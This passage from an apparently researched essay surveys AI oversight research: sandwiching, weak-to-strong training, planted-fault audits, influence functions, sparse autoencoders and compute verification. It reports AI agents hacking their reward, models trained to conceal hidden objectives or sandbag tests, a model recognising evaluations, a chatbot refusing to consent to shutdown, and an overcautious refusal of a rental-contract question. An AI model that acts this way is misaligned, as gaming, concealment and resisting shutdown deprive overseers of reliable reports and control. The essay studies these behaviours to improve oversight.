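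Recchia's own participants answered questions meant to be hard for non-specialists. They scored 71 percent after talking to a model, while the model alone scored 75 percent. In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Sandwiching seems to me a sound design, but the 2022 result is weak evidence that people can oversee a model that knows more than they do.

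### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Experiments with people are slow. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, removed them by letting a small model play the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model on the correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
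3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it can do.

The performance gap recovered uses the supervisor's performance as the baseline and that of a copy of the large model trained on correct answers as the ceiling, so a student that reproduced the supervisor's labels perfectly would score zero. The hope is that the large model can already do the task from pretraining, so the labels only need to indicate which task to do.

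The OpenAI team used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers | Nearly 80% |
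| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% in some pairs of similar size | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next | Higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Training the student first to predict the text of the answers, ignoring which ones people preferred | 10 to 20 points higher |

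Reward modelling, which RLHF depends on, gave the worst result. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further development. They also did not run the reinforcement learning step, where a model would start to exploit any errors the reward model had learned.

The design keeps the gap in ability but replaces the human supervisor with a small model. Its results therefore apply to people only if students treat human errors the way they treat a small model's errors, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Larger students copied their supervisor's mistakes less than smaller students did, but their pretraining had included an enormous amount of human writing and nothing that taught them to imitate a small language model. A superhuman model may be excellent at predicting what a person would say, mistakes included, and could learn to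 do that instead of giving its best answer. Burns's team also gave students labels with artificial errors, and the students did better when the errors were hard to imitate.

Burns and colleagues also worried that pretraining had made the tasks too easy. The students' training text probably included correct human answers to similar questions, but no text contains examples of superhuman performance. As a partial check, the team used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from pictures without labels. These students still did much better than AlexNet. The team also suggested having third-grade children supervise strong models, to test whether human errors differ from those of weak models.

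### A high score that did not carry over

Later work has improved the method and made its limits clearer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree:

$$\text{error of student} \le \text{error of teacher} - \text{disagreement between them}$$

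If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The result is attractive because a supervisor can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers, but the supervisor would still need some way to know that the assumptions hold.

Another approach is to let the strong model decide when it needs a weak label. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports that this worked in all its experiments, but the strong and weak models in them differed only in size. Future models may also differ in how they reason and plan.

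In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the question in reinforcement learning. They trained models to reason with too few examples, with rewards that were sometimes wrong, or with a proxy reward that didn't require known correct answers. In models that learned something general, the reward and performance on new problems rose together for a long period. Models whose reward quickly reached its maximum had memorised instead. One small Llama model failed in all three conditions, but succeeded in all three after the team gave it further pretraining on the subject and examples of written-out reasoning. The same weak supervision can therefore work or fail depending on a model's earlier training, so it is risky to generalise from one model to another, even if they are the same size.

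In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days refining four of the best existing methods, using a student with 4 billion parameters and a teacher with 0.5 billion, and recovered 23 percent of the gap on a chat dataset. AI agents then worked for another five days, or 800 hours across all the agents, and recovered 97 percent at a cost of about $18,000. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 with a shared forum and access to an evaluation server, and that the gains vanished in production. In its technical account, Anthropic acknowledges that the agents hacked the reward in ways its researchers had not foreseen. It considers the main bottleneck to be finding measures that agents can improve without overfitting to them.

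The result did not hold in the move from a small test model to a production model, which is a much shorter step than the move to a superhuman one. This may be partly because the agents could keep checking their progress against a score. Bowman's participants also saw the correct answer after each question, and Burns's team checked its methods against correct answers many times during development, although it held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Nobody will have such feedback when supervising a system on questions that no one can answer. Cotra's original rule, that non-experts should succeed without any verdict from the experts, is a stricter test than any of these experiments applied.

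### Models with a planted fault

Some oversight methods are meant to catch a model that is hiding something. Researchers can't measure how well such a method works on ordinary models, because they don't know which ones are hiding something. But they can train a fault into a model and ask other people to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking as a hidden objective and used adversarial training to make it conceal that objective. Four teams of auditors examined the model without knowing what the objective was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Also in 2025, Taylor and colleagues found that auditors who could see only a model's outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The results may differ because of the auditors' access, but the planted faults were different too.

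The results show that auditors can find hidden objectives, but three successes in four attempts is very little data. If the teams are treated as a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. The results also don't measure how often auditors would report a fault in a model that had none.

An audit of this kind uses real auditors, tools and a real language model, but the fault is planted. It therefore relies on the assumption that a planted fault is about as hard to find as one that arises by itself. That assumption could fail if, for example, the model reveals the fault when asked. *AuditBench* addresses this by training models with a wider range of hidden behaviours to resist revealing them, to varying degrees, and compares auditing tools on all of these models.

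One tool compares a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning (a shorter round of training on narrower data) and infers what the fine-tuning was about. This suits a planted fault, which researchers usually add in a distinct final stage of training. It may help much less with a fault that developed gradually over the whole of training, because there is no clear point before the fault to compare with.

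Researchers could narrow the difference by creating the conditions for a fault without choosing the fault. Irving described one such case to 80,000 Hours, in which a team that included Owain Evans trained a model to write code with security holes and the model also began to praise dictators. Anthropic saw similar effects after training models in environments where they could hack the reward. Auditors could practise on models like these, whose developers know roughly when the fault appeared but did not design it.

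### Does evidence from weaker models still count above human level?

Irving doubts that findings from existing models will carry over to models above human level. He expects some kind of shift when models pass that level, and all existing data come from before it. He told 80,000 Hours that he and Dario Amodei were already sketching this disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. As Irving recalls it, Amodei thought that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew.

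Irving's scepticism comes partly from experience. Around 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. The team then trained it on poetry, and it readily wrote racist poems. His interviewer suggested that a more capable model would avoid racism in poems too. Irving replied that a current Claude model had recently refused to help with his rental contract because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack.

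He also gave an example from Go. If a program trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns moves that work only against that opponent and loses badly to a strong player. A model trained on human judgements might similarly become good at satisfying people and bad at the task.

Paul Christiano has argued, more optimistically, that researchers can choose methods whose requirements they can test on present models. If a method relies on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand those of today's models. If it relies on a model being unable to tell a test from real use, they can check whether today's models can. Such a method might still fail one day, but there would be no particular reason for it to fail just when models become dangerous. In 2022 Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in advance and measure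 whether a remedy worked. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2026 by testing debate as a remedy during training.

One objection is that future systems may work differently in ways that break the test. For example, a model that keeps notes outside itself could store information where a tool for reading its parameters would never find it. Christiano himself has also pointed out that if people do the judging in training, a model may learn to behave well only where people can catch it. The failure would then appear only above human level.

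The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because researchers can use a less capable supervisor instead of waiting for a more capable model. In Irving's Go example, a stronger player exposes the bad habits. Sandwiching and weak-to-strong training similarly use a model that surpasses its supervisor while someone else can still check the answers. If a problem arises because the model is better than its supervisor, these experiments can reveal it now.

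The main question is whether human level is special for any other reason. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why it might be: models learn from human text, which contains no superhuman performance, and they are unusually good at imitating people. Weakening the supervisor doesn't reproduce either condition. I think this makes stand-ins more reliable for finding faults than for showing that a method is safe. A method that succeeds with a weak supervisor may have benefited from conditions that won't last. If it fails, the failure needs a good explanation before anyone trusts the method with a human supervisor.

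Some faults also appear only with more ability than present models have. Obfuscated arguments are one example, and Irving said that companies neglect such obstacles partly because they don't yet show up at the current scale. People found this fault years ago by debating physics problems with each other, so the most capable model available is not always the best stand-in for future systems.

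## Which methods were waiting for computing power and software?

Influence functions and sparse autoencoders both use mathematics that was decades old when researchers first applied it to large language models. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had more weight. Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally has one meaning. Either could help a supervisor who can't judge an answer directly, by showing which training data influenced the answer or what the model was computing when it produced it. Researchers could run both on small models from early on, so they didn't need a stand-in for either method. To use them on large models, they needed a way to make the calculations practical, and then evidence that the results were useful.

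### Where influence functions came from

Robust statistics studies how far a few bad data points can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974) approached this in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* using what is essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to the data.

Suppose 100 measurements have an average of 10, and someone adds a measurement of 110. The influence of the new value on the average is its distance from the average, which is 100. Dividing that by the original number of measurements gives a predicted rise of 1 in the average, close to the actual rise of 0.99. This shortcut is much more attractive for a model that costs millions of dollars to retrain than for an average, which is easy to recalculate.

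Statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s used influence functions to find data points with an outsized effect on simple models, but their datasets were tiny. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) mentions a 1980 paper that worked with 24 data points and 10 parameters.

For a neural network, the influence of a training example *z* on some quantity *f* is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

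Here θ is the list of the model's parameters, and *L*(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*, which is high when the model predicts *z* badly. *f* is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. ∇ stands for a gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The ⊤ turns the first gradient from a column into a row, so that the whole product is a single number. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss over all the training data, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. Each entry of *H* gives how the slope for one parameter changes when another parameter changes.

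The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which *z* pushes the parameters. The inverse Hessian adjusts this push so that the parameters move furthest in directions that barely change the loss on the other training examples. The gradient of *f* converts this movement into a change in the output. Dividing the result by the number of training examples estimates the effect of adding one more copy of *z*.

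The obstacle is *H*, which has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the number of entries is

$$(5.2 \times 10^{10})^2 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{21}$$

At two bytes per entry, the matrix would fill more than five billion one-terabyte drives. Inverting a matrix takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the cube of its width, in this case about 1.4 × 10³². A computer doing a billion billion operations per second would need over four million years. Faster computers alone would not have solved this, so researchers had to find a method that avoided storing and inverting the full matrix.

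### Good estimates on small networks, poor ones on deep networks

Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian matrix by using a technique from 1994 that multiplies it by any list of numbers. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeating it many times gives an approximation to the inverse. Packages such as TensorFlow also helped by computing derivatives automatically, so a user had to specify only the loss.

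"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" estimated how removing a training image would change a model's loss on a test image. It tested the estimates by removing training images one at a time and retraining the model. On a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. The test used a small network because repeated retraining took a lot of computation.

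The method also found faults that a simpler check missed. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a hospital dataset, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. A model trained on the data then made many wrong predictions about children. Inspecting its parameters did not make the cause obvious, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. Influence functions identified the four children, who were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential training examples.

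The success did not extend to larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with the results of retraining for progressively larger image classifiers. For the handwritten digit that each network got most wrong, the correlation was 0.95 with a small network of about 2,600 parameters and 0.24 with the 50-layer ResNet-50. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both images tested. The decline was uneven, and the estimates did well for some fairly deep networks on a different set of small photographs.

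Basu and colleagues also tested a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The estimates still got worse as the team added layers, and the usual approximation to the inverse made them only slightly worse. Unlimited computing power would therefore not have fixed the method. On ImageNet, the "true" answers were unreliable, which may be another reason for the result there. When the team trained the model a little longer on all the data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, enough to hide any effect of removing a single picture.

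### A different question with a better answer

The formula assumes that training has found the one best set of parameters. Large networks break this assumption in two ways: many different sets of parameters fit the data equally well, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the error to these two problems. They then identified a question that a modified version of the formula does answer:

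$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta',\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta') + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

This describes a trained model, with parameters θ, that gets a small push of size ε from the example *z*. The term *Dᵢ* penalises changes in the model's output on each of the *N* training examples, and the last term penalises changes in the parameters, with strength λ. The new parameters θ(ε) minimise the total. The influence formula keeps the same form, but *G* + λ*I* replaces the Hessian *H*, where *G* is a closely related matrix that never has negative curvature and *I* is the identity matrix. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the result as the exact influence on a different object, not an approximation to the original one.

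This made the mathematics sound but served the original purpose somewhat less well. People who ask where a behaviour came from usually want to know what would have happened without the data, while the new question covers only small changes to the model they already have. An example that set off a major reorganisation early in training could get a low score because the finished model no longer depends on it in the same way.

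### Reaching 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had used influence functions on were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using an approximation called EK-FAC.

EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and replaces the layer's matrix with two small ones, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its share of the full matrix has 16 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 1 million and 16 million entries, and EK-FAC adds a correction for each of the 4 million parameters, for a total of 21 million numbers. Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.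 On an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the accuracy of the older iterative method and was orders of magnitude faster when they had several outputs to explain. They measured accuracy by how well the methods answered the question that Bae's team had defined, because retraining took too much compute.

Scoring the training examples was a second obstacle. Researchers have to compute the gradient of each example, and doing this for the whole training set would take as much computation as training the model. They would also have to repeat it for each output they wanted to explain. Grosse and colleagues compressed the calculations for each output so that they could keep hundreds in memory and compare each training gradient with all of them at once. Even so, they could search only part of the data, at least 10 million passages in most of their experiments.

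Grosse and colleagues studied, among other outputs, a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man close to death in a desert. They concluded that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning. An overseer would like to be able to tell imitation from planning, but this evidence is indirect, because the refusal came from a larger model fine-tuned as an assistant, while the influence calculations used smaller models that had only been pretrained.

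No single training passage explained much. In the eight cases plotted, no passage had an influence above 1, the level at which one extra copy would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. Unexpectedly, influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases in a passage appeared in the opposite order.

### Are the influential examples the right ones?

Running the method is now fairly routine. *Usable XAI* (2024) applied EK-FAC to open models of up to 13 billion parameters, and researchers described at least two software libraries for language models in 2026, Bergson and *dattri-LLM*. Developers of these techniques often use the scores to filter or reweight training data, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of such changes.

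In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high scores go to examples that really taught the model something. They picked a property, such as the correct use of "himself" and "herself", and trained one model on all the data and another on the data without the sentences with that property. If only the first model learned the rule, the removed sentences had presumably taught it. The team then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences were among those removed.

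The best method found up to 86 percent for sentences like "there are few cars", but only 30 percent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35 percent for facts. BM25, a keyword search formula from the 1990s, found the reflexive sentences every time but did worse than influence functions on most of the other tests.

These figures probably make the method look worse than it is. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the rule, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to "the boy hurt himself". For facts, removing the sentences that supported them lowered the Wikipedia-trained model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, so the model had learned many facts in other ways. But the test also gave influence functions an advantage that an auditor would seldom have, because it compared scores for a correct sentence with scores for a nearly identical incorrect one. For two of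 the four grammatical rules, the method needed that comparison to work well.

The models in this test were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and the test would be hard to repeat on a large model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours to check its attributions by retraining. Computing power now limits the checking of influence functions more than their use. Sindlinger's team also cites 2025 work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

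### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers learn little from reading these numbers one at a time, because a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the model represents more features than there are numbers in a list. It can do this if each feature corresponds to a pattern across many numbers and only a few features are present at once.

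Sparse coding looks for such patterns. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to small patches of nature photographs. Their program learned a dictionary of elements from the photographs and rebuilt each patch by adding a few of them together. The elements looked like short edges at different angles, similar to the patterns that some cells in the brain's visual cortex respond to.

A sparse autoencoder does the same with a model's activations. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its task as finding sparse, linear reconstructions. In the standard version, training minimises

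$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x), \qquad f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

*x* is the list of activations, *fᵢ*(*x*) is the strength of feature *i*, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. *W* and *b* are the autoencoder's parameters, with *e* marking those that encode the activations and *d* those that decode them. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves most features switched off. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalises every active feature according to its strength, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Suppose λ is 0.1. A reconstruction with an error of 0.5 and a total feature strength of 10 has a loss of 1.5. A less accurate one with an error of 0.8 and a total strength of 4 has a loss of 1.2, so training favours it.

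Olshausen and Field's program solved a small optimisation problem for every patch. An autoencoder learns to produce the features in a single step, which takes much less computation across billions of tokens. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used one on a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Many had recognisable meanings, such as text in Arabic script or DNA sequences. The next year Adly Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the team turned it up, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Roughly 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never became active, which left about 12 million in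 use.

### Useful for what?

Nobody has a list of a model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Researchers therefore relied on indirect measures, such as how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations, and on whether the features made sense to people. In 2025 two teams evaluated dictionaries on practical tasks instead.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that had helped develop sparse autoencoders, tested whether the method could detect harmful intent in users' prompts that differed from the training examples. It did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

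Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoders under four conditions that might favour them: very little data, unbalanced categories, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average in all four, and combining it with autoencoder features brought no consistent improvement. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, which makes the finding more credible.

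These results are less surprising given how the method works. A probe learns from labelled examples of what it has to detect, whereas an autoencoder has to describe everything at once, without labels, and discards whatever it fails to reconstruct. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) uses this difference to argue that the failures all involve acting on concepts researchers already know, while the successes involve discovering concepts they don't. The argument is persuasive within its limits, but the paper concedes that the most important problems may involve acting on known concepts.

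Another possibility is that researchers were measuring dictionaries badly. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some models a single direction accounts for up to 99.9 percent of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder that captures this direction scores very well even if it misses much of the rest. One dictionary explained 99.96 percent of the total variation but only two-thirds of the variation outside that direction. In affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when the researchers retrained the autoencoder. Removing the direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of top features that two runs had in common from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Some of the early dictionaries therefore had a repairable fault, but better agreement between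 runs does not establish that the features are useful.

Audits are a natural place to look for unknowns, because auditors don't know in advance what a model may be hiding. In the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders alongside searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the model into revealing its objective. Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared features before and after the later stages of training. Some of the features that grew most were related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was recognising tests as tests. Suppressing such features made it misbehave more often in some tests. Neither audit measured how much the autoencoders contributed beyond what simpler tools would have found.

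### What held each method back

For influence functions, the main delay was in finding and applying an approximation. The two-matrix shortcut behind EK-FAC dates from 2015 and its correction from 2018, but researchers developed both to speed up training. No one used them to compute influence functions for a large language model until a 2023 study, whose first author, Roger Grosse, had co-written the 2015 paper. Computing power mattered for the search through training data, and still does. The mismatch between the formula and deep networks was a separate problem that needed new theory.

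Sparse autoencoders depended more on raw computing power. The training objective hardly changed between the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, while the largest dictionary grew to about 8,000 times the size of the one Bricken's team concentrated on. For a model with 5,000 activations at the chosen point, an autoencoder with 34 million features would have about 340 billion weights, more than many language models. The method also had to wait for language models worth analyzing. Engineering advances such as Rajamanoharan's improved the dictionaries, but the basic method worked without them.

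An error-correcting code can come with a proof of what it will do before hardware is fast enough to run it. Neither of these methods had a comparable guarantee, so researchers had to establish their usefulness by experiment, and they did most of that work after scaling up. On some tasks, one method performed worse than keyword search and the other performed worse than logistic regression, both much older techniques that need much less computing power. Those comparisons did not require a frontier model. Sindlinger's team estimates that repeating its experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours on networks of a 2019 design, so a similar test was probably feasible well before anyone reached 52 billion parameters.

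## Can verification methods be designed before the hardware and proof tools exist?

Cryptography can provide a proof of what a method will do before it is practical to run, which influence functions and sparse autoencoders lacked. Researchers hope to use such proofs, along with inspections and repeated computations, to check claims about how a developer trained a model, what a data centre ran, or how a system will behave. The checks matter most between parties who don't trust each other, such as rival companies or governments. A good test result is of little use if an inspector can't confirm that the company is running the model that was tested.

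### Keeping a record of training

A finished model is a list of numbers, and the list alone does not establish which data or how much computing went into it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021):

1. During training, the developer saves a snapshot of the model's parameters every *k* steps. The record also includes the settings, the order of the training examples and a hash of the data, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change.
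2. A verifier picks some of the snapshots, loads each one and repeats the training steps that followed it.
3. The verifier compares the result with the next snapshot and accepts that stretch of training if the two are close enough.

Developers save snapshots anyway, so the method adds little computation, but it does require storage. Saving a 405-billion-parameter model every 1,000 steps during a million-step run would produce 1,000 snapshots of about 810 gigabytes each, or 810 terabytes in total.

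The weak point is "close enough". GPUs don't always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects rounding, so an honest repetition gives a slightly different model. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance δ, which *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) defines by the condition

$$\varepsilon_{\text{repr}} < \delta \ll d_{\text{ref}}$$

Here ε is the error from repeating honest training, and *d* is the distance between models from separate runs with different random choices. If the tolerance δ is too small, honest developers fail, and if it is too large, a false record can pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds that the distance measure reduces all the parameters to one number, so several different sets of snapshots can fall within the tolerance. A matching record then shows only that the declared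 history is plausible. Researchers found these weaknesses without special hardware, and Jia co-authored both critiques.

The record also covers only the runs that a developer declares. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way for governments to detect undeclared runs. Firmware on each AI chip would occasionally log a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The data centre would store a full record of every declared run, and inspectors would check that each snapshot came from a declared run. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

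Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If an undeclared run used 1 percent of a company's chips and left a snapshot on each, inspecting 300 chips at random would find at least one snapshot with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

Shavit presented this as a list of problems to solve rather than a finished system. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, and many lacked the security features the design needs. The system also could not stop anyone from copying a forbidden model once it existed.

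### Moving the check outside the chip

Three years later, the chips still did not exist. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and classed proof of training as requiring research and development, meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype. Some chips already have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can certify which program it ran. Ansari reports that GPU versions do not yet support workloads across several chips, while frontier training uses hundreds or thousands. Ansari also cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

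Several researchers have responded by moving the observation outside the chip. A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can add taps to any existing data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting them on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps compute hashes of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. The data go to a closed facility, so the auditor never handles trade secrets.

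*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a related design in which the facility repeats the declared computation. Each side supplies computers that it trusts, and the two sets of results must agree. This removes the need for a chip that both sides trust, which may be the hardest component for two rival states to agree on. The two sides would still need a shared building, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise calls for a mutually verified data centre, along with special-purpose hardware in ordinary data centres. The design also doesn't address data centres unknown to the verifier. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* calls this a very important problem but leaves it out of scope because the solutions are more political than technical.

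The tolerance problem has become easier too. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) report making the training of a 7-billion-parameter model exactly repeatable on eight GPUs, which reduced speed by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. A verifier can then require an identical result instead of allowing a tolerance. One common way of dividing a model among chips is still a problem, because making it repeatable cuts the bandwidth between them by 64 to 89 percent. The call for the 2026 *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* also lists, as an open question, how to design checks that hold up against both random variation and deliberate manipulation.

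Prototypes now exist for parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot the company is building, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes its findings, including failures. Both firms develop verification technology, so their optimism deserves some skepticism, but a hostile test with published failures is the kind of evidence the field has lacked.

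A simpler mechanism limits the speed of connections between groups of chips, since training needs much more communication than running a finished model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from running a model. This advantage may not last, because startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, as Ansari notes.

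Demand for such tools has grown faster than the tools themselves. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the time Willison wrote about it, the letter had 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) describes a need to verify that a slowdown is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at once. The letter shows that the developers who would have to accept inspection want the tools, but it isn't evidence that the tools will work.

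Verification of training records therefore still lacks trusted equipment in real data centres. Hardware firms can build the taps, but data-centre operators have to install them, and governments have to agree on the shared facility and find undeclared sites. Shavit's firmware would also need chip makers to cooperate. Some checks need no new equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code.

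### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff developed the idea in the 1980s and published the standard account in 1989. For a language model, the statement might be that a particular output came from a particular model and input. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the weights that prevents it from switching models later. It then proves, without showing the verifier the weights, that it knows weights that match the fingerprint and give the claimed output.

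Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a long sum. A protocol from 1992 called sumcheck proves such sums efficiently. Suppose the developer claims that

$$v = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1,\ldots,x_n)$$

where *g* is a polynomial and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*. With *n* = 30, the sum has about a billion terms. The protocol works as follows:

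1. The developer adds up all the variables except the first and sends the result, a polynomial *s*(*X*) in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = *v*, picks a random number *r* and sends it back.
3. The developer now has to prove that the sum equals *s*(*r*) when the first variable is fixed at *r*. This is a problem of the same kind with half as many terms.
4. After *n* rounds, only one value of *g* is left, and the verifier checks it with the help of the commitment.

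If *v* is false, the developer has to send a false polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so each round misses the lie with probability at most *d*/*p*. For degree 2, 30 rounds and a prime *p* near 2²⁵⁴, the total chance of missing it is at most about 60/2²⁵⁴, which is negligible. As in the prime-counting debate, each round halves the problem, but here a random number replaces the opponent who had to know where the error was.

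Some operations in a model don't reduce to such sums, so the developer instead proves that each of their input-output pairs appears in a public table. The developer also has to convert the model's numbers to whole numbers or fixed-point fractions, so the proof is about a slightly rounded copy of the model.

### What a proof costs now

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) includes a table of the computing requirements that developers reported for their proof systems. The developers used different hardware and settings, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

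| System | What it proves | Reported proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | One output of GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds | CPU server |
| DeepProve (2026) | A whole answer from Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens a minute | CPU server |
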